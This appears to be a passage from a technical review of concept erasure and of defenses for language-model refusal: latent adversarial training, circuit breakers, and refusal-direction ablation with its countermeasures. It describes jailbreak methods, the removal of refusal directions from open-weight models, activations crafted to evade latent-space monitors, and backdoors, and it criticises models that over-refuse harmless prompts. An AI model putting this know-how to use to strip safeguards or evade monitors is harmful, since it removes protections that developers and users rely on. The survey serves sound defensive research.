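1. Train a small network with one hidden layer to produce a representation $R$ that minimises $\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Z)$ minus weighted terms for $\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X)$, $\mathrm{HSIC}(R,X_i)$ and, if task labels $Y$ are available, $\mathrm{HSIC}(R,Y)$.
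2. Find the functions of $R$ that covary most with $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$ while having zero covariance with every function of the concept label. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The values of these functions become the next input, $X_{i+1}$.

The second step makes faint task information easier to detect, so the next encoder is less likely to discard it. The repetition also matters. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the second step, leakage fell but then levelled off above chance, even with four hidden layers.

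The tests covered gender in the biographies and race in tweets labelled for sentiment or for mentions. The representations came from BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. After each round, ten fresh attackers tried to recover the concept. Three were networks with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines with Gaussian kernels. Leakage was measured as the best of the ten scores.

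An earlier result shows why a single type of attacker would not have been enough. On the output of one strong encoder, the networks scored no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues applied the second step to reduce the dimension of the same output, the networks did as well as the support vector machine. The original output had therefore still contained the concept, but the networks had failed to learn it.

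When task accuracy is plotted against leakage after every round, Obliviator's curves reach chance-level leakage on all three datasets. The best earlier method stopped 12 to 14 points above chance with BERT fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above with unmodified BERT. The last few points took Obliviator the longest to remove. On the biographies, cutting gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and going from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. By the end, a network with five hidden layers could barely fit the gender labels of its own training examples. This is stronger evidence of erasure than a failure on new examples, which might only mean that the attacker had overfitted.

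Task accuracy fell least when Obliviator could use the task labels, and it fell less on DeepSeek's representations than on BERT's. Akbari and colleagues infer that the drop reflects how a particular model stores the two attributes, and not necessarily a link between them in the world. They also say that they solve a non-convex problem numerically and that guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

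### Reconstructing everything except the concept

Simai and colleagues keep the HSIC penalty but protect the remaining information in another way. HSIC is a good test for zero dependence, they argue, but a poor quantity to maximise, because its size depends on the kernel and two representations with the same HSIC can hold different amounts of information. They use a *conditional autoencoder* instead. Its encoder $e$ turns $X$ into a code $R$ of 512 numbers, and its decoder $d$ receives the code together with the true concept value and tries to rebuild $X$. The loss has two terms:

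$$\mathbb E\,\|X - d(R, Z)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R, Z).$$

The decoder is given the concept, so the code needs to contain only the other information the decoder requires. Training uses no task labels, and afterwards the defender releases only $R$.

The theorem behind the method assumes that $X = f(U, Z)$, where $U$ is all the content other than the concept. It assumes that $U$ and $Z$ are independent, and that $f$ never gives the same output for two different inputs. If the decoder then rebuilds $X$ perfectly and $R$ is independent of $Z$,

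$$I(X;R) = H(X\mid Z) = H(U),$$

and no other deterministic encoding that is independent of the concept keeps more information about $X$.

The proof expands $I(X;R)$. The encoder computes $R$ from $X$ alone, so $I(X;R) = I(X,Z;R) = I(Z;R) + I(X;R\mid Z)$. The first term is zero because $R$ is independent of $Z$. The second is $H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid R,Z)$, which equals $H(X\mid Z)$ because $R$ and $Z$ together determine $X$. For a rival encoding that is also independent of $Z$, $H(X\mid R,Z)$ may be positive, so its $I(X;R)$ can't be larger. Once $Z$ is fixed, each $X$ corresponds to exactly one $U$, so $H(X\mid Z) = H(U)$.

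The opening example shows how strong the theorem's assumptions are. Write the number as $x = sU$, where $U$ has variance 1 and $s$ is 1 in the first class and 2 in the second. When $x = 2$, $U$ could be 2 in the first class or 1 in the second, and an encoder can't tell which from $x$ alone, so the theorem doesn't apply. If a second number records the class, the encoder can divide the first number by the right $s$ and drop the second. This leaves $U$, which is independent of the class and keeps all the other information. This kind of erasure therefore works best when the concept can be predicted perfectly from the original representation. Gender in the biographies comes close, since attackers predict it with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, compared with only about 80% for race in the tweets about mentions.

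The independence assumption fails for the biographies because women and men are unevenly spread over professions. Simai and colleagues tested such failures on artificial data with three content variables, one of which they tied more and more closely to the concept. A newly trained network's accuracy at predicting the concept stayed near the chance level of 25% throughout. The two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code, while the related one became gradually harder to recover.

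On the biographies it preserved more than Obliviator did at a similar level of gender leakage, where guessing scores 53.7%:

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Obliviator's higher BERT figure comes from the version that uses profession labels. On the tweets about mentions, the autoencoder only matched that version. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, so the figures are for favourable cases, but gaps of 13 to 18 points on BERT are too large to dismiss for that reason.

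### The ideal solution and the trained one

The theorem describes a code that satisfies both conditions but doesn't show that training will find one, and Simai and colleagues found signs that it had not. They tested the codes for independence by shuffling the concept labels 500 times and checking whether the real HSIC was larger than expected by chance. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples, using a threshold at which about one would fail by chance. With 1,000 examples per sample, none of the 20 showed dependence. With 5,000, dependence appeared in 13 samples of the tweets about mentions and in 10 of those about sentiment. The codes therefore still contain information about the concept that an attacker with enough data could detect.

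How much the attacker recovers depends on the attacker's method. On the tweets about mentions, where guessing scores 50.1%, a network with four hidden layers recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of similar examples, with 57.3%. On the biographies, the same three types of attacker scored within about three points of guessing. This is probably good enough for a developer who wants a fairer classifier, but it is less reassuring for one who promises privacy against attackers with unlimited data.

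Another test covered attackers who know the defense and try to reverse it. The decoder can also convert a representation if the defender gives it a concept value different from the true one. Simai and colleagues used this to turn toxic states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B into non-toxic ones, and compared it with a linear-style method that gives the converted states the mean and covariance of non-toxic ones. Newly trained probes identified which states had originally been toxic with 86.8% accuracy before any edit, 71.3% after the matching method, and 77.1% after the autoencoder. The matching method is an invertible formula, and the probes' accuracy rose to 84.9% once the attacker had undone it. The autoencoder compresses each state into a smaller code and has no exact inverse, so the probes' accuracy stayed at 77.1%. A defender who tested only the edited states would therefore have chosen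 the matching method, even though it is weaker against an attacker who can reverse it.

### The most that perfect erasure can keep

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, reached the same ceiling without assuming an autoencoder. If an edited representation $R$ depends only on $X$ and reveals nothing about $Z$, then

$$I(R;X) \le H(X\mid Z).$$

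A defender may decide to keep more than this, but every bit above the ceiling reveals at least one bit about the concept.

A simple case has four equally likely inputs. Group A produces $x_1$ or $x_2$, and group B produces $x_3$ or $x_4$. The input carries two bits, one of which is the group. Sending $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $r_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ to $r_2$, hides the group and keeps the other bit, which is the most any representation can keep while hiding the group. This works because the groups have no inputs in common and their input probabilities match after relabelling.

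If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. Suppose group B produces $x_3$ three quarters of the time. The defender can send $x_3$ to $r_1$ with probability two thirds and otherwise to $r_2$, and always send $x_4$ to $r_2$. Both groups then produce each output half the time, but the randomness destroys information, and $R$ keeps about 0.66 bits of a possible 0.91. In general, the defender has to choose a common output distribution and then match every group to it with as little randomness as possible. Finding the best match is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, but a greedy algorithm gets within 0.53 bits of the best match.

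On artificial data with known, matching distributions, the resulting functions reached the upper limit on retained information. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while two nonlinear methods hid the concept but compressed the data into a small region. On GloVe vectors and OpenAI embeddings, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee no longer held exactly. The functions still leaked less than earlier methods and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones.

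Reaching the ceiling doesn't ensure that the retained information is useful. In the four-input case, a defender could also send $x_1$ and $x_4$ to $r_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ to $r_2$, which still hides the group and keeps one bit. But if the task is to recognise $x_1$ and $x_3$, the earlier pairing solves it perfectly, while this one is useless to anyone who doesn't know the group. Both pairings have the same entropy, so a defender also needs task labels, or some preference for keeping similar inputs together, to choose between them.

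### Accuracy lost when concept and task are correlated

Even the best pairing can't preserve a task that is correlated with the concept. If $R$ is independent of group membership, every classifier that uses $R$ predicts yes equally often in both groups, a property called *statistical parity*. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between their *base rates*, the shares of each group for which yes is correct. This is the same bound that appeared earlier with disease rates in chest X-rays.

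Suppose the base rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and the classifier says yes to a share $q$ of each group. In the first group, the shares of correct and predicted yeses differ by $|0.7 - q|$. Each mistake changes the predicted share by one person at most, so the error rate is at least that large. In the second group it is at least $|q - 0.3|$. Together,

$$|0.7 - q| + |q - 0.3| \ge 0.4.$$

With $q = 0.5$, each group has an error rate of at least 20%, so if the groups are equally large, accuracy can't exceed 80%. This limit holds for any encoder, because the only property of the classifier that the proof uses is how often it predicts the positive class.

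Partial erasure lowers the minimum total error. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the total variation distance between the groups' representations. This distance also determines the highest accuracy, averaged over the two groups, that any attacker can reach. If no attacker can exceed 55%, the distance is at most 0.1, and the errors in the example must still add up to at least 0.3. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) uses the attacker's lowest error rate, averaged in the same way, to bound how far any decision made from the representation can depart from parity.

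Zhao and Gordon also trained an adversarial encoder on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. Without the adversary, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.275, and the rates at which the classifier predicted yes for the two groups differed by 0.189. A moderate adversarial weight cut that difference to 0.032 and raised the summed error only to 0.295. A weight ten times larger cut the difference only slightly more, to 0.028, but raised the summed error to 0.360. The lower bound on the summed error was only about 0.17 at that point, so much of the lost accuracy came from the training method.

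Obliviator has a similar excess on tweets when race and sentiment are correlated. Akbari and colleagues used the same imbalances as the INLP experiment and erased race from the representations of DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. The table shows sentiment accuracy as the attackers' accuracy on race falls.

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Unedited | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
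|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were uncorrelated, removing race lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At 80% skew, the base rates of sentiment in the two racial groups are 0.8 and 0.2, so exact parity would cap accuracy at 70%. Accuracy fell to 57.8% even though attackers could still recover some information about race, so the cap can't explain the whole loss. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of HSIC and makes it harder to find an encoder that removes race and keeps sentiment.

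## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training aims to keep a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, intact when the representation changes, whereas concept erasure aims to leave nothing in the representation for an attacker to read. During training, a simulated attacker searches for the small change to the hidden activations that does the most damage, and the network learns to behave correctly despite it. The method has made chat models much harder to jailbreak (trick into answering requests they should refuse). However, no proof guarantees this protection, and it can fail against attacks the training didn't cover.

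### The inner attack and the outer update

Split a network with weights $\theta$ into two parts: $f_\theta$ computes the activations at a chosen layer, and $g_\theta$ turns them into an output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big).$$

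Here $y_i$ is the correct output for input $x_i$, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation, and the budget $\epsilon$ is its maximum length. The inner search finds the worst perturbation for each example, and the outer update changes the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation.

Suppose a model represents a harmful request as (2, 2) and a harmless one as (−2, −2), and refuses when a weighted sum of the two numbers is positive. With weights (1, 0), the harmful request scores 2. An attacker who can move the representation a distance of up to 2.5 lowers the first number by 2.5, which gives (−0.5, 2) and a score of −0.5, so the model complies. With weights (0.71, 0.71), the request scores 2.83. The same attacker can lower this score only to 0.33, so the model still refuses.

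Training can move the model from the first set of weights towards the second. With logistic loss, the update adds a multiple of the perturbed representation, (−0.5, 2), to the weights, which lowers the first weight and raises the second weight. In this example, training against the worst perturbation favours a model that combines two redundant carriers over one that relies on either alone.

In a real network, no formula gives the worst perturbation, so the attacker looks for it with projected gradient descent. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, describe a typical training step for a model with eight billion parameters:

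1. Run a batch of prompts through the model and add perturbations to the token vectors that enter the first layer and to the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
2. Calculate how each entry of the perturbation affects the attacker's loss, and move the perturbation a short way in the direction that helps the attacker. If it is now longer than the budget, here 6, shrink it to that length. Do this 16 times.
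3. Update the weights four times to make the correct answer more likely under the perturbation.

The next batch gets a new perturbation fitted to the updated model. Many developers also add a loss on ordinary, unperturbed prompts, because otherwise the model could do perfectly in training by refusing everything.

### Choosing the attacker's target and the layer

In the objective above, the attack is *untargeted*. The attacker only has to make the correct output less likely, so the defender needs no examples of bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a *targeted* version in which the attacker tries to produce a particular harmful answer. If $c$ is a refusal and $r$ a harmful answer to the same request, the attacker minimises

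$$-\log P(r \mid x,\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x,\delta)\big),$$

and the model minimises the same expression with $c$ and $r$ exchanged. The attacker may perturb only the activations of the prompt, since the two sides train on different answers.

When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untargeted training gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most jailbreaks. It did much worse against one that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and another that writes the first words of the model's answer. A plausible reason is that a model can fail to refuse in many ways, including by producing gibberish, so an untargeted attack may do little to push the model toward compliance.

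The defender must also choose where to add the perturbation. The earliest place is the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) perturbed the embeddings in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Finding a harmful string takes a long trial-and-error search because words are discrete, but an attacker can adjust embeddings smoothly by following gradients.

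Perturbing hidden layers lets the attacker act on more abstract information. A small shift along a few directions in a deeper layer may make a dangerous request look harmless, while doing the same at the input may take a long and unusual prompt. Some perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible input, so the attacker is stronger in training than in deployment. Casper and colleagues got their best results for transformers by perturbing a fairly early layer. Sheshadri and colleagues did better by perturbing four evenly spaced layers than by perturbing one. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) trains the model against ablation of the refusal direction instead of searching for a perturbation.

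### The founding experiments

Researchers had trained image classifiers under hidden-layer perturbations since at least 2018, mainly to resist small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues asked whether the method could also protect against attacks the developer had not anticipated. They planted *backdoors* (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in models, then trained the models further on clean data with random perturbations, adversarial perturbations of the input or embeddings, or adversarial perturbations of a hidden layer.

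Their image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors, and they tested it against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They judged each method by its best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. By this measure, perturbing a hidden layer during training improved results 68% more than perturbing the input, both against the 18 attacks and against backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. For backdoors triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. Training on perturbed inputs often made the classifier more vulnerable to the 18 attacks.

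The results for text were less consistent. In a classifier of violent passages, hidden-layer perturbations improved results by only about 1% over embedding perturbations. Casper and colleagues also planted the same backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments with different training data. Hidden-layer perturbations removed the backdoors better in one experiment, while embedding perturbations worked better in the other. Every method strengthened the backdoors under some settings. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks.

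Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted perturbations to the embeddings and four hidden layers during ordinary refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to search for strings that make the model comply. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

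| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| First words of the answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The success rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the answers. A second automatic judge put GCG's success rate against the original model at 59.6% but ranked the training methods similarly.

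The main competing defense was R2D2, which keeps generating new adversarial prompts while it trains the model to refuse them. On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training matched or outperformed R2D2 on all but one measure. Latent training needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as latent training.

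Targeted perturbations also removed backdoors from five language models when the defender didn't know the trigger. In one model, the average safety score of answers to prompts with the trigger rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.78 when Sheshadri and colleagues added perturbations. This result is much better than that of Casper and colleagues, but the defender now had examples of the general kind of harmful text that the trigger released. Perturbations helped less when the aim was to make a model permanently forget hazardous knowledge. Repeated training on two examples restored 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% without perturbations.

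Some of the evidence on the embedding-only method comes from a later comparison in *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026). On Llama 2, the method lowered GCG's success rate from 40% to 16% but raised PAIR's from 15% to 37%. This suggests that embedding perturbations resemble the effect of GCG's strange strings more than that of PAIR's fluent rewriting. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice of layer, because the embedding and hidden-layer methods used different training data.

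### Cheaper training and abstract traits

Most of the remaining computation goes to the inner search. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight search steps take about two thirds of the computation. For language models used as classifiers, they ran the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, then applied the perturbation to the full model. They also froze the model's weights and trained only a small correction to its activations. With both changes, they used 29.6% less computation per step and trained 0.0118% as many parameters, but robustness fell moderately.

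The correction failed when it covered only the last token, although a classifier reads its answer there. The next layer's attention block also brings in the perturbations at earlier tokens. Let $\alpha_t$ be the attention that the last token pays to an earlier token $t$, $\Delta_t$ the perturbation left at that token, and $W_V$ the matrix that attention applies to each vector before mixing them. He, Lin and colleagues prove that the output at the last token shifts by at least

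$$\Big\|\sum_t \alpha_t W_V \Delta_t\Big\| - E,$$

where $E$ covers changes in the attention weights and errors in the correction itself. If two earlier tokens each receive a weight of 0.2 and their perturbations each shift the mixed vector by 5 in the same direction, the first term is 2, even if the defender has restored the last token perfectly. Covering a window of tokens at the end of the prompt worked much better, as did placing the correction in early or middle layers.

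A second line of work uses less training data. Le and colleagues replaced thousands of harmful requests with 66 statements about personality. The model learned to agree with 45 statements about traits such as following rules and cooperating, and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice, while the inner attacker tried to reverse each answer. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for the usual form of latent training and 5 to 11 hours for the embedding method. The next table shows the results on Llama 3. TAP is another attack that rewrites requests, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

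| Training | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Score on benign requests | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17% | 27% | 25% | 26% | 99% | 75.4% |
| Embeddings, refusals | 1% | 1% | 26% | 19% | 92% | 67.7% |
| Hidden layers, refusals | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 92% | 45.8% |
| Hidden layers, traits | 5% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 99% | 73.7% |

Le and colleagues suggest that training on traits strengthens one of the many personas a model can adopt, and that this persona avoids harm in general. A control experiment supports the idea that the content matters. When they reversed the answers, so that the model agreed with statements about malice, TAP's success rate rose from the original 26% to 38%.

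Traits worked less well on Llama 2, where it reduced GCG's success rate only from 40% to 34%. The usual form of latent training reduced that rate to zero, but the model's score on benign requests fell from 78% to 13%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found little such damage with a different set of benign requests, so the measured side effects of latent training depend on the test.

Latent adversarial training also leads models to refuse harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. On a test of such prompts, Le and colleagues report refusal rates of 99.6% after the usual form of latent training and 97.3% after trait training. They present this as an improvement, but a model that refuses 97.3% of harmless requests is barely more useful on them than one that refuses them all. Merzouk and colleagues, who include Le, did better with a revised version on Qwen3-8B. The model refused 66% of these prompts,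 compared with 53% for the original model and 99% after the usual form of latent training. Attack success was close to zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Two of the jailbreaks were adaptive, because they used the defended model's gradients to search for strings. But all five change only the prompt, so they don't show what an attacker who edits activations could do.

### Circuit breakers

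Circuit breakers (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also train a model through its activations, but without an inner attacker. They act on the representations of harmful outputs (Young, 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). The defender trains the model so that its activations during a harmful answer point in a different direction from the original model's, while its activations on ordinary text stay close to the original's. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the altered activations should make the answer break down, regardless of how the prompt elicited it.

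Circuit breakers gave less protection in later tests than the first results had suggested. Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024 that attacks on the input embeddings succeeded every time, and Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defenses, including circuit breakers. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that detectors that monitor a model's activations for signs of harm also failed against adversaries who optimised against them. Some designs held up better, and evasion could lower the model's performance on a complex task.

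### What a perturbation budget covers

Defenders argue that latent training can cover attacks nobody has thought of. Suppose a new jailbreak turns a request $x$ into $x'$, and let $f$ give the activations at the trained layer. If the two differ by at most $\epsilon$, then $f(x') = f(x) + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. A model that refuses under every such perturbation will also refuse $x'$, even though the developer never saw it. Developers can't list every possible prompt, but many prompts may work by producing similar changes inside the network. The results on 18 unseen image attacks, unknown backdoor triggers and jailbreaks after trait training all give this argument some support.

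The argument assumes that the model withstands every perturbation within the budget, but 16 gradient steps may not have found the worst one.

Even perfect robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness to larger perturbations. In the earlier example, the weights (0.71, 0.71) protect the harmful request at (2, 2) against every perturbation of length up to 2.5. Directional ablation along (1, 1) moves the request to (0, 0), a distance of 2.83, which is only slightly larger than the perturbations in training, and the refusal score falls to zero. A larger budget would cover this case, but it could also include the activations of harmless requests, and the model would then learn to refuse those too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. Using one budget for all directions is also crude,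 because activations naturally vary much more along some directions than others.

Robustness to perturbations at one layer may not carry over to another. If the layers after the perturbation pass on changes to only the first of two numbers, the later layers are never trained on changes to the second. An attacker who edits activations further along can change the second number directly. Perturbing several layers at once during training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since the attacker can edit a layer in between or every layer.

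Unusual inputs can also be far from anything in the training data. The perturbation budget covers a small region around the activations of each training request, but a long jailbreak may contain hundreds of tokens with no counterpart in the original request. In manual tests, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 3 model still answered a dangerous question framed as curiosity about history.

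Casper and colleagues edited activations during training as a stand-in for unknown inputs. They did not intend the method to stop an attacker who can edit activations, so a successful ablation doesn't refute their case. It still matters to developers who publish their models' weights.

### What happens to the refusal signal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent training concentrated the refusal signal, though they had expected the perturbations to disperse it. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with untargeted perturbations at the fourth layer. Their result differs from what the two-number example might suggest. Latent training there favoured a model that uses both carriers, so it could have been expected to spread refusal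 over more directions and make ablation harder.

Researchers computed the difference in layer 14 activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular components, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction at every layer and token and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

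| Training | Variation in first component | Variation in second component | Refusal rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Perturbed hidden layer | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

The model with the most widely spread signal kept the most refusals after ablation, and the model with the most concentrated signal kept the fewest, as expected if redundancy protects a behaviour. Abbas and colleagues measured the spread separately from the attack. But the comparison covers only three models. The difference between the original and the latently trained model is small, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that latent training made ablation easier is weak. The advantage of embedding training is much clearer.

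The refusal direction from the latently trained model was also the most effective against all three models. The latently trained model withstood the original model's direction better than its own, so a defender who tested it only with the original direction would have overestimated its robustness to an attack that recomputed the direction. Ablation worked best at layer 14 in every version, so the signal had not moved to another layer.

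A different kind of adversarial training did change the layer. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of R2D2, which trains on adversarial prompts rather than perturbed activations. At each checkpoint, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's responses to safe prompts. They also measured how often GCG attacks succeeded, using both a fixed set of prompts and prompts generated anew for each checkpoint.

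| Training step | Layer of best direction | Success of reused prompts | Success of fresh prompts | Refusal of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 24 | 0% | not tested | 100% |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The early checkpoints resisted every attack because they refused everything, and they gave no useful answers to 60 harmless requests. As the model became helpful again, attacks began to succeed, and tests with reused prompts greatly underestimated their success rate. Over the same period, the best direction moved from a late layer to the first, but the *effective rank* of the candidate directions, which equals 1 when they all lie along a single line, stayed near 1.24. Young cites this result as evidence against the idea that stronger safety training must spread refusal over more dimensions.

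This relocation is limited, because late layers could still separate harmful prompts from safe ones. But editing those layers now disturbed the model's response to safe prompts too much to meet Lan and colleagues' criterion. Ordinary fine-tuning, without any attacker, moved the best direction to an early layer sooner, by step 50. It also left the model far easier to attack, with reused prompts succeeding about half the time. The move therefore doesn't explain R2D2's robustness, and adversarial pressure may not have caused the move.

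## Removing and rebuilding refusal directions

Latent adversarial training guards against many changes to a model's activations. Other defenses focus on one attack, directional ablation of refusal. This attack mainly threatens open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can edit its activations or weights. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 public copies of open models with weakened safety behaviour.

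### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al.) reports that ablating one direction in each of 13 chat models suppressed refusal. Coalson and Hong repeated the ablation on 200 harmful requests in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026). The attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 92.0% in Llama 3 8B, from 2.0% to 91.0% in Gemma 2 2B, from 1.0% to 66.5% in Llama 2 7B, and from 1.5% to 60.0% in Gemma 2 9B. They also found that six prompt-based jailbreaks all weakened the activation signal along the same direction, by up to 83%, so an attacker who can only write prompts may exploit the same weakness.

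Researchers disagree about whether this direction is the whole mechanism of refusal, and Young reviews the evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for refusal directions and found cones of them, in which mixtures of a few basic directions also control refusal. Piras and colleagues suppressed more refusal by removing several directions than by removing one. But Wang and colleagues could steer safety refusals along a single dimension, and Joad and colleagues found distinct directions that had nearly the same effect when added to the activations. In Llama 3 8B, one dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller ones, such as one linked to role-play, only adjusted it.

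These findings are compatible because refusal can show up along several directions without being redundant. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two numbers exceeds 1.5. If harmful requests are at (2, 1), both numbers carry the signal, but ablating the first leaves a sum of 1, so the model complies. If harmful requests are at (2, 2), ablating either number leaves a sum of 2, so the model still refuses. Coalson and Hong call the first kind of model *fail-open* and the second *fail-closed*. By this standard, the four models they attacked were fail-open, regardless of how many directions carried the signal.

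### Training refusal to survive ablation

One defense trains the model to refuse even when its refusal direction has been removed. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), developed by Yu, Do and colleagues, does this on a random share of training steps. In the version Muhamed and colleagues trained, each of these steps removes the direction from three quarters of the layers. The training program re-estimates the direction every four steps so that the simulated attack keeps up with the changing model.

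Labunets notes that ablating the refusal direction approximates the perturbation that damages refusal most, which makes ReFAT similar to latent adversarial training, though it needs less compute. According to Young, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

DeepRefusal, a 2025 method, ablates the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It also starts some training answers with the opening of a harmful reply, so the model learns to return to refusing. Young reports that it cut attack success by about 95%. However, it calculates the direction only once, before training begins. When Coalson and Hong attacked a Llama 3 8B model trained this way, ablating a difference-in-means direction succeeded on 16.0% of requests, and ablating one found by gradient search succeeded on 37.5%.

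Developers can also spread refusal over the response, so that it doesn't depend on the first few words. Abu Shairah and colleagues do this with long, explained refusals. Another method trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Coalson and Hong found that this recovery training worked well on some models but barely changed Gemma 2 9B. A jailbreak that scrambles the word order of a request succeeded 82% of the time both before and after.

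A further experiment suggests that this happened because the recovery training left Gemma 2 9B dependent on the same refusal direction as before. The jailbreak reduced the trained model's activation along its refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that direction while the model wrote its answer, attack success fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

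### Decoy directions

An attacker has to estimate the refusal direction from a sample of prompts, and the estimate can be wrong. Young mentions an experiment that found no working refusal direction when the harmless prompts were matched to the harmful ones by topic. Muhamed and colleagues (September 2026) try to cause such errors. Their method, decoy direction optimization, rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large signal unrelated to refusal. An attacker who compares harmful and harmless prompts then finds mostly the decoy.

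Each rewritten neuron measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, a quantity $a$, and writes

$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

into the model's activations. Here $u$ is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1.3$, the value for Llama 3 8B, the factor multiplying $s\,u$ is 4.84 when $a = 2$ but only 0.36 when $a = -2$. The decoy is therefore much stronger on prompts that already activate refusal.

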